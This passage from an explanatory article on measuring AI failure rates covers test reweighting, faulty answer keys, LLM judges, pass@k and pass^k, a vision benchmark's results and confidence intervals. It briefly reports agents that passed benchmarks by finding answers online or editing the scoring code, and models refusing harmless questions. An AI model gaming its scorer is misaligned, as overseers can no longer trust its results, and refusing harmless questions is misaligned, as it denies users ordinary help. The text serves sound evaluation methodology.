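| Blurred | 20% | 5% | 1.0% | 15% | 3.0% |
| All | | 100% | 2.4% | 100% | 4.6% |

The plain test error is 2.4%, but users would see failures on 4.6% of their photographs, mainly because blurred photographs are three times as common in use as in the test.

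In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) tested this method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. They ran 100,000 scenarios and divided them into 1,000 regions by the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the position of the goal. They used the success rate in each region to predict how the robot would perform under four new mixtures of scenarios. They then ran another 100,000 simulations for each mixture, and every prediction came within 2% of the observed result.

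The simulation suited the method unusually well because its three variables described nearly everything that affected the outcome. Reweighting corrects the shares of the groups but assumes the failure rate inside each group stays the same. If the blurred photographs in the test were slightly out of focus and those from users are badly smeared, the 20% no longer applies. The same problem arises if the correct answers change. Finer groups help, but their number grows quickly. Dividing three variables into ten ranges each gives 1,000 groups, and dividing six gives a million. A group with no test items has no measured failure rate to reweight.

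The deployment shares must also be accurate. Estimating them does not always require labeled data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that weather records could supply them for a vehicle tested in Palo Alto but meant for Seattle. Small groups also make the estimate less reliable. In a test of 1,000 photographs, the blurred group has only 50 items and 10 failures. If 13 of them had failed by chance, the reweighted estimate would have risen from 4.6% to 5.5%.

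### Errors in the answer key

Reweighting cannot correct a wrong answer key. In τ-bench, for example, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, according to Princeton and to Rabanser and colleagues. The faults include wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy and ambiguous instructions. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) published the audit behind this count and also describes the instructions of 31 airline tasks as under-specified, so the total depends on how strictly one defines a fault.

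In one faulty task, the policy allowed compensation for a delayed flight only after the customer changed or canceled the reservation. The customer wanted to do neither, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults capped airline scores at roughly 70%, so even a perfect agent would have a failure rate of about 30%. After they corrected the tasks and clarified the instructions, GPT-5's measured failure rate fell from 54.7% to 21.1%, with no change to the model. Part of this drop may have come from clearer instructions making the tasks easier, but the unclear original instructions were also a fault of the test.

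Similar problems persist in the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who canceled two reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The scoring program marked this as a failure because the answer key listed $1,628, which included the canceled reservations.

When a model rarely fails, a few wrong answer keys can account for most of the measured failures. Suppose a model truly fails on 1% of items, 3% of the keys are wrong, and every item with a wrong key counts as a failure. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4.0%. About three quarters of the recorded failures are then due only to wrong keys. If developers halve the true failure rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to about 3.5%.

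An error rate of 3% in the answer key is not high. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined samples of 160 items from four language datasets and found that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. Several language models relabeled the items, and two experts reviewed every item where the models' combined answer differed from the original label. Correcting the labels raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%.

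This kind of review favors the models, because the experts did not check items on which the models agreed with the label. A tester who reviews only recorded failures introduces the same bias, because the review can only lower the failure rate. Suppose the tester rechecks the 40 wrong answers in the log and finds that 10 were correct. If 2% of the 940 answers marked correct are actually wrong, the tester has removed 10 false failures and missed about 19 real ones. Adjudication should therefore include a random sample of passes.

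Agents can pass without doing the task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents found a benchmark's answers online or changed the code that scored them. It also lists errors that lowered scores, including a bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16% on HCAST, a benchmark of software tasks. The automatic checker in τ²-bench also misses failures. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the checker caught, on average, 53% of a task's near-misses. On two dozen airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the airline's database, so the checker cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing.

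### Errors by automatic judges

Testers often use a language model as a judge when answers are too varied for a fixed key. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *c* the probability that the judge catches a real failure, and *a* the probability that it wrongly fails a correct answer. The measured failure rate is

*m* = *fc* + (1 − *f*)*a*

This is the formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), rewritten for failures instead of correct answers. With *f* = 1%, *c* = 90% and *a* = 3%, the measured rate is 0.9% + 2.97%, or about 3.9%. When failures are rare, almost all answers are correct, so even with a small false-alarm rate, false alarms can outnumber real failures.

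Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for the true rate:

*f* = (*m* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. In the example, the correction gives the true rate, (3.87% − 3%) / 87% = 1%. The tester must estimate *c* and *a* from a calibration set, a sample of answers scored by both people and the judge. The correction remains valid if the proportion of failures differs between the calibration set and the test set, provided that the judge's error rates on correct answers and on wrong answers are each the same in both sets.

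At low failure rates, small errors in *a* have a large effect on the corrected rate. Suppose people confirm 200 answers as correct and the judge marks 6 of them as failures, which gives *a* = 3%. If it had marked 8, the estimate would be 4%, and the corrected failure rate would be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem when checking whether models recommended titles from a given catalog. For the MovieLens film catalog, one of the judge's accuracy estimates was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The judge's error rate also ranged from 2.3% on MovieLens to 21.8% on Amazon products, so a correction estimated on one kind of item may not work for another.

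*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using a small set with expert labels and a much larger set with only the judge's labels. It uses constrained maximum likelihood, which looks for the values within fixed limits that best fit both sets. This can rule out impossible estimates such as a negative rate, but the result still depends on whether the limits are right.

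When failures are rare, it may be better not to use the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same human labels to measure the failure rate directly. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers and many labels are available, their condition implies that a judge that is right 95% of the time helps only if the true failure rate is above about 6%. A judge that is right 99% of the time helps only above about 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat direct human labeling.

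### Severity

A failure rate counts minor and severe failures equally, so costly failures need a separate figure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists errors that agents made on τ-bench's airline tasks. One agent refunded $200 for a delay instead of $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer's budget was $1,000.

O'Brien and colleagues counted harmless failures and collisions separately. Their robot failed to reach its goal without causing harm in 4.18% of scenarios and hit the obstacle in 5.47%, for a total of 9.65%. They then limited the goals passed to the robot's controller, which made the robot wait for the obstacle to pass. Collisions fell to 0.007%, while harmless failures rose slightly to 4.81%. The total failure rate alone, which fell by about half, would not show that collisions had almost disappeared.

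Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks on which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Four tasks with low-severity violations therefore count as much as one with a high-severity violation, though an airline and its customers might disagree with that weighting. The researchers leave this safety score out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

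Aviation regulators instead set separate limits for different levels of severity. Pai explains that the acceptable probability of a failure falls as its worst credible effect becomes more serious. For minor effects, such as physical discomfort for passengers, the limit is one in a thousand per flight hour. A tester can likewise define severity classes in the failure rule and report a separate rate for each.

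## If a model passes a test item once, will it pass again?

The log records one attempt at each of 1,000 items. If the tester ran the same items again, the model would probably fail some of the 940 it passed and pass some of the 60 it failed, because language models often give different answers to the same input.

### Why answers change between runs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random from them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent choosing an action. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, 20.2% of passing the case to a person, 14.2% of asking a question and 1.9% of denying the request. Temperature is a setting that controls how random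 the draw is. At 0.5, the same scores give an 86.9% chance of looking up the order and a 0.1% chance of denial. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

Answers can still vary at temperature zero. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which changes with server load, affects the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the model picks. The model then generates every later token from a different text. Willison (2025) quotes research from Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of the variation in hosted models to changing server load.

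An experiment on older models supports that explanation. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) ran five models ten times at temperature zero on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of 100 college mathematics questions. It was right at least once on 88 and every time on 44. But when the researchers ran a small Llama model on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, its answers did not vary.

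Agents' results also vary because web pages, databases and response times change between runs. A tester can remove this variation by recording the tools' outputs and replaying them, but users will still encounter it, so a test without it may overstate how consistent the agent is in use.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If two equally good agents each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a two-point lead from single runs is weak evidence of an improvement.

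### Fixed failures and random failures

The average score also doesn't show whether a model fails the same items each time. Two models can both have a 10% failure rate even if one always fails the same 10 of 100 items and the other has a 10% chance of failing any item on any attempt.

| Expected number out of 100 items | Always fails the same 10 | Fails every item 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fail in a single run | 10 | 10 |
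| Fail in both of two runs | 10 | 1 |
| Pass at least one of four runs | 90 | 99.99 |
| Pass all four runs | 90 | 65.6 |

A single run cannot distinguish these models, but two runs nearly can. The difference affects what to do about the failures. Retrying does not help with the first model, but its developer can study the ten items it fails. The second model usually succeeds on a retry, which is useful only if someone can recognize a correct answer.

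Real agents can come close to the first pattern. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, one agent attempted 50 tasks five times, with a new random seed for the tasks each time. It completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four of the runs, and six in none. Its average score was 87.2%. Counting a task as passed if any of the five attempts succeeded would raise the score only to 88%.

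*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks the same way, into consistently solved, inconsistently solved and never solved. These labels depend on the number of runs. A task on which an agent succeeds 20% of the time has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of being labeled "never solved" after five runs.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarize repeated attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

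pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

pass@k suits a programmer who can run a set of tests on several candidate programs and keep one that works. It is misleading for a voter who asks for a registration deadline four times and gets two different dates. pass^k suits work that nobody checks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend this kind of all-of-*k* reporting, because ordinary capability scores do not measure the probability that a system performs correctly each time it is needed.

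The tester does not know *p* and has to estimate both measures from *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded. The standard estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the first estimator as an average over every possible group of *k* recorded attempts, and the second works the same way.

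If a model answers an item correctly in 5 of 6 attempts, its single-attempt success rate is 5/6, or 83%. Of the C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four attempts, only 5 leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4, the chance that four attempts all succeed, is 5/15, or 33%. The estimate of pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is 100%, because any four of the attempts include at least three successes.

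Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead, which gives (5/6)⁴ = 48% here, overestimates pass^4 on average. For example, if a model succeeds half the time, its true pass^2 is 25%. In two attempts, it succeeds zero, one or two times with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The shortcut gives 0%, 25% and 100% in these cases, which average 37.5% when weighted by their probabilities. The standard estimator gives 0%, 0% and 100%, which average 25%.

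For an individual item, the standard estimator is zero whenever the item has fewer than *k* successes. For that reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran each task 20 times, reports the shortcut for pass^k despite its bias. The standard estimator is better for an average over many items, where overestimates on other items offset the zeros.

The tester should estimate pass^k for each item and then average over the items. Raising the overall accuracy to the fourth power instead would give 0.9⁴ = 65.6% for both models in the table, which is right only for the second.

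Both estimators assume the attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this requires earlier attempts to leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. An airline agent that cancels a booking on its first attempt can't cancel it on the second unless the tester resets the database.

Attempts may also share conditions, a problem that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) analyzes. Suppose an agent always succeeds on days when its search tool works well and succeeds 80% of the time on other days. If the two kinds of day are equally common, its average success rate is 90%. Four attempts on different days all succeed with probability 0.9⁴ = 65.6%, but four attempts on the same day all succeed with probability (1 + 0.8⁴)/2 = 70.5%. Running all the attempts in one afternoon would therefore overstate how often a customer who uses the agent once a week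 gets four good results in a row.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied pass^k to questions that most people find easy. The benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that test the same skill with different wording, details or images. In one family, the model lists the colors of certain letters in a picture, such as the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The researchers ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models, without tools, and a language model graded the answers.

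Their main measure is family pass^4, the probability that four attempts at each of the four prompts all succeed. It is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 estimates, so one error has a large effect. If a model answers three prompts correctly in all six attempts and the fourth in five of six, it is right in 23 of 24 attempts, or 96%, but its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 33% = 33%.

| Model | Single-attempt accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
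|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. The gap widens partly because family pass^4 requires 16 successes rather than one.

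Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because in almost every family at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. This standard is generous because the 16 attempts cover four different questions, so a model that always answers three of them correctly and never the fourth would meet it. GPT-6.2 Astra behaves much like this. Its pass@4 and pass^4 on single prompts differ by only 0.4 points, so it fails mostly on prompts that it almost always gets wrong. The difference for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is 31 points, so its results on the same prompt vary far more. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half from prompts with mixed results.

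The variants reveal failures that repeating one prompt would miss. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four prompts. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant of the seed prompt. That variant had 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts had 11 failures in total.

### What selecting difficult prompts does to the rates

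The researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They applied a similar filter to the variants, with two more models. They also required that a failure look absurd for an advanced model. Because of this selection, the prompts are not a random sample of easy questions.

This makes the benchmark a debug test, and its failure rates should be higher than those on easy questions in general. In an invented example, if one easy question in twenty would pass the filter and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed the other nineteen, its 2.2% failure rate on the benchmark would correspond to about 0.1% on easy questions overall. The true figure depends on how the questions are written and what people ask.

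However, this filter could admit many prompts that every model usually answers correctly. If five models each had a 5% chance of failing a prompt on any attempt, the probability of at least one error in the 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Of the 18 models in the results, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the filter did not use those models' mistakes. But outputs from the evaluated models did inform the later quality audit and the choice of which variant to drop from each family.

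Newer models may also share weaknesses with their company's earlier models. The later filter used three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so shared weaknesses would make the prompts somewhat harder for newer Gemini and Claude models than for newer GPT models. The ranking of companies is therefore less certain than the finding that accuracy falls when every attempt must succeed.

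Selection has the opposite effect on the human baseline. Four people answered each of 315 candidate seed prompts with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The researchers then dropped families whose seed was solved by fewer than three of the four people, along with others that had ambiguous prompts or similar faults. On the remaining 136 seeds, 90.8% of the human answers were right. Part of this increase comes from removing questions that people had got wrong.

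The human score of 90.8% also can't be compared with a family pass^4 of 92.4%, because people answered only the seeds, and only once. If a person had an independent 9.2% chance of error on each attempt, they would have a 0.908¹⁶, or 21%, chance of answering correctly 16 times in a row. People may well be more consistent than that, but the study did not measure this.

### How missing answers lower pass^k

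Of the 58,752 attempts, 5,823 failed. Wrong answers made up 95% of the failures, refusals 3%, outputs cut off at the length limit 2% and harness errors 0.1%. A language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning helped little with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

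Availability failures can lower pass^k by more than their share of attempts. All the refusals came from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%, because one refusal can make a family fail even when every other answer is right. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless, which matches the rule for answerable questions within a system's stated scope.

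### Agents over two years of releases

Rabanser and colleagues also included rewording and repetition in a broader study of agents. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors and on 165 GAIA tasks, in which an agent browses the web, reads files and runs code to answer a question. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

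Their measure of outcome consistency is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task *t*. A task that succeeds in all five runs or in none contributes 1. Four successes or one contribute 0.36, and three or two contribute 0.04. The current version of the paper corrects a mistake in this calculation that readers found in an earlier preprint, so consistency scores from old copies should not be used.

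An agent that fails every task every time has perfect consistency, so the measure needs to be reported with accuracy. Consistency can also fall as an agent improves. If an agent goes from no successes in five runs to three on every task, its accuracy rises from 0% to 60%, but its consistency drops from 1 to 0.04. Using only five runs also slightly overestimates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2.

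They cap their robustness ratio, the accuracy after a change divided by the original accuracy, at 1:

*R* = min(Acc_changed / Acc_original, 1)

Because the score is capped at 1, a chance rise in accuracy counts as no change, but a chance fall lowers the score. An agent unaffected by the change will therefore average slightly below 1.

They calculated this ratio for three kinds of change. In the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. A formal question about the population of France's capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". A rewording that lost a detail would look like a robustness failure, so this kind of test requires checking that each version keeps the original meaning. The second test changed the format of data and tools, for instance by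 writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM or renaming a field.

The third test injected faults, such as timeouts, server errors, refused connections and incomplete data, into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. The published pseudocode retries a faulty call up to three times before returning an error to the agent, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%, so a lasting fault reaches the agent in only 0.2 × 10.5%, or about 2%, of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls per task would encounter at least one such fault in about a third of its tasks.

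### Reliability rose less than accuracy

For most models, robustness to faults and to format changes was close to the maximum of 1. Few faults reached the agents, so this shows that they cope with occasional errors but not how they would handle a tool that is down for an hour. Rewording produced larger differences between models, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording has less effect on τ-bench because only a few sequences of actions are valid there, while on GAIA a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

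Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability (a score that reflects calibration), improved only slightly over the two years while accuracy rose steadily. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The gains were small partly because fault and format robustness, which make up two ninths of the score, were already close to 1 and could not rise much. The consistency results are more worrying, because agents often failed to repeat their own successes and small models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

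Rabanser and colleagues defend separate reliability metrics against the objection that they are redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They accept that a model that is always right is also consistent and withstands every change in the test, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same score can differ as much as the two in the table of 100 items, and only the one that fails the same items every time lets a company identify the tasks it should not delegate.

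In Humanity's First Exam, ranking the 18 models by single-attempt accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by family pass^4, the rate at which a model gets through a whole family four times without error. Only two neighboring pairs change places, so repeated runs added little for choosing between those models. But a buyer could not have inferred from one model's single-attempt accuracy of 95.6% that its family pass^4 was only 80.5%. The objection to repeated runs is therefore stronger for rankings than for decisions about whether a model is dependable enough to work unsupervised.

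Rabanser and colleagues also used only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and a single agent set-up for each. The set-up is the software around the model that determines which tools it has and what happens after an error. A set-up that checks each booking before submitting it might make the same model more consistent, so the scores apply to models in these particular agents. The researchers also warn that running the agents at temperature zero may have made them look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures that some need for their best accuracy.

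## How certain is the rate, and what does a test with no failures show?

The log of 1,000 items contains 60 failures, a rate of 6.0%. Another 1,000 items from the same source might contain 52 failures or 67. A tester can calculate how much the count is likely to vary, and so how far the true rate may be from 6.0%.

### The standard error and the normal interval

When each failure scores 1 and each success 0, the expected score of an item is the failure probability *p*. The variance (the average squared distance from that value) is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent items add up, so the number of failures in *n* items has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The failure rate is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error:

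SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The tester does not know *p*, so they use the measured rate to estimate the standard error. For the log, this is √(0.06 × 0.94/1,000), or 0.75 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the rates from many large tests form a bell curve around the true rate, with about 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors. The usual 95% confidence interval, often called the normal or Wald interval, is therefore 6.0% ± 1.5 points, or 4.5% to 7.5%.

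The width of the interval is proportional to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many items. For a margin of ±*E*, the tester needs *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*E*² items. Measuring a 6% rate to within one percentage point takes about 2,170. Rarer failures take more items to measure with the same relative precision. A margin of half the rate takes about 1,520 items if the rate is 1% and about 15,350 if it is 0.1%.

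Using the measured rate in place of *p* makes the interval unreliable when failures are few. If a model passes all 20 test items, the measured rate is 0, the standard error is √(0 × 1/20) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 20 successes proved that the model never fails. With one failure in 20, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a failure rate can't be negative.

### Two intervals that work for small tests

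The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the measured one. It keeps every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the measured rate. Take the test with one failure in 20 items, a measured rate of 5%. A true rate of 20% would have a standard error of 8.9 points, and 5% is within 1.96 × 8.9 = 17.5 points of it, so 20% stays in. A true rate of 25% would allow a distance of 19.0 points, and 5% is 20 points away, so 25% is out. Solving for the exact limits gives

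(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p̂* is the measured rate and *z* is 1.96. The result is 0.9% to 23.6%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. For the same test, its upper limit is 24.9%, the failure rate at which the chance of seeing one failure or fewer is 2.5%. Its lower limit is 0.1%, the rate at which the chance of seeing one failure or more is 2.5%. The method guarantees that at least 95% of its intervals contain the true rate, but the share is usually higher than 95% because the intervals are wider than necessary.

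For a test of 20 items with no failures, the Wilson interval is 0% to 16.1% and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0% to 16.8%.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate. (This is unrelated to test coverage.) A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, which researchers can check by simulating tests of a model whose true rate they have chosen.

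Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true accuracies drawn evenly between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which redraws the observed results many times to see how much their average varies, also contained the true accuracy less often than intended. It has the same problem as the normal interval on tests with no failures, since redrawing from 20 successes can only produce successes. Wilson intervals came close to the intended coverage, as did Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior assumption about how likely each rate is.

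These sizes are common. Bowyer and colleagues cite a benchmark with 15 mathematics problems, another with 75 machine learning competitions, and others whose subtasks average 55 examples. They accept that the normal interval works for benchmarks with thousands of items, but they don't name a minimum safe size, because it depends on the case and the better methods are just as easy to use.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) repeated the comparison with more extreme rates, simulating 12 true pass rates between 2% and 98%. Arawjo ran the simulations while developing evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small tests. The table gives the average coverage of intervals meant to reach 95%. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian.

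| Interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 80 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.1% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true rate 98.6% of the time with 15 items and 97.6% of the time over all test sizes, and its coverage never fell below 95.0% for any combination of size and rate. The lowest coverage was 90.8% for the Wilson interval and 16.6% for the normal interval. The normal interval's coverage fell that low because the interval has zero width when a test contains no failures. If a model fails on 2% of items, 74% of 15-item tests contain no failures, and the normal interval misses the true rate in all of them.

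The normal interval did better on small samples drawn from real benchmark results, with coverage of 84.9% at 15 items and 94.9% at 100. But it does worst when failures are rare, so it is a poor fit for a tester who expects few of them. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results and advises against the bootstrap below 100 items, and evalstats reports no statistics below 15. Clopper-Pearson is still a sensible choice when understating the failure rate would have serious consequences.

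### Related items and repeated runs

All these intervals assume independent items. Suppose instead that the items come in groups of *m*, such as several questions about one state's voting rules, and that any two results in a group have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the number of failures in a group is then *mp*(1 − *p*) for the items themselves plus *m*(*m* − 1)*ρp*(1 − *p*) for the pairs. Compared with independent items, the variance is larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

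DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective sample size. For the hundred questions that depend on one changed registration deadline, *ρ* is 1, the design effect is 100, and the effective sample size is 1. Weak correlation also reduces the effective sample size. If the 1,000 items in the log came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4 and the effective sample size about 294. The interval around 6.0% would widen from ±1.5 to ±2.7 points.

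The effective sample size is an approximation. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) warns against using it in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which the failure rate varies from group to group. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian version of that model was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. The normal interval's coverage was too low on small grouped tests, even after correction for the groups.

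Repeated runs of one item also form a group. Suppose a tester runs each of 1,000 items five times, and results for the same item have a correlation of 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 5,000 runs give as much information about the failure rate on new items as single runs of about 1,190 independent items. The 4,000 extra runs therefore add about as much information as testing 190 more items once each.

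The calculation changes if the tester only wants to know how the model performs on these particular items. For the model that always fails the same 10 of 100 items, the rate on that test set is certain, but the rate on new items has a Wilson interval of 5.5% to 17.4%. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures*, Ye (2026) cites a code generation experiment in which Zhou and colleagues pooled all runs as if they were independent. Their interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. A report on repeated runs should state which of these two rates its interval describes.

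Evaluators should also state what they counted. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Counted by prompt, the rate is 1.2%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too. The card did not give the number of harmful responses, which could have been anything from 4 to 20 (0.24% to 1.2%) if one was enough to count a prompt.

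### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A fails on 60 of 1,000 items and model B fails on 45. If each model were tested on its own set of items, the variances of the two failure rates would add, giving the difference of 1.5 percentage points a standard error of 1.0 point. The 95% interval would run from −0.5 to 3.5 points, so B might not be better.

If both models answered the same items, the tester can ignore those on which they had the same result. Suppose both failed on 40 items, only A failed on 20 and only B failed on 5. With *b* = 20 and *c* = 5, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

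√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The standard error is 0.5 points, half of what it was with separate items. The interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5 points, which is good evidence that B fails less often. Pairing helps here because the models share 40 failures. Difficult items raise both failure rates, so they no longer obscure the difference between the models. If the models failed on unrelated items, pairing would hardly reduce the standard error.

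Recommendations for small paired tests conflict. Bowyer and colleagues favor a Bayesian interval that accounts for the correlation between the two models. In Arawjo's later simulations, Bonett and Price's adjusted normal interval had better worst-case coverage than that Bayesian interval, produced fewer false alarms, and ran much faster. Its coverage never fell below 90%, which makes it the safer default.

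When two models are tested on separate items, detecting a small difference between low failure rates takes a very large test. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Showing that a single model's failure rate is below 1% can take far fewer items.

### When no item fails

If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent items, the probability of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

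*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

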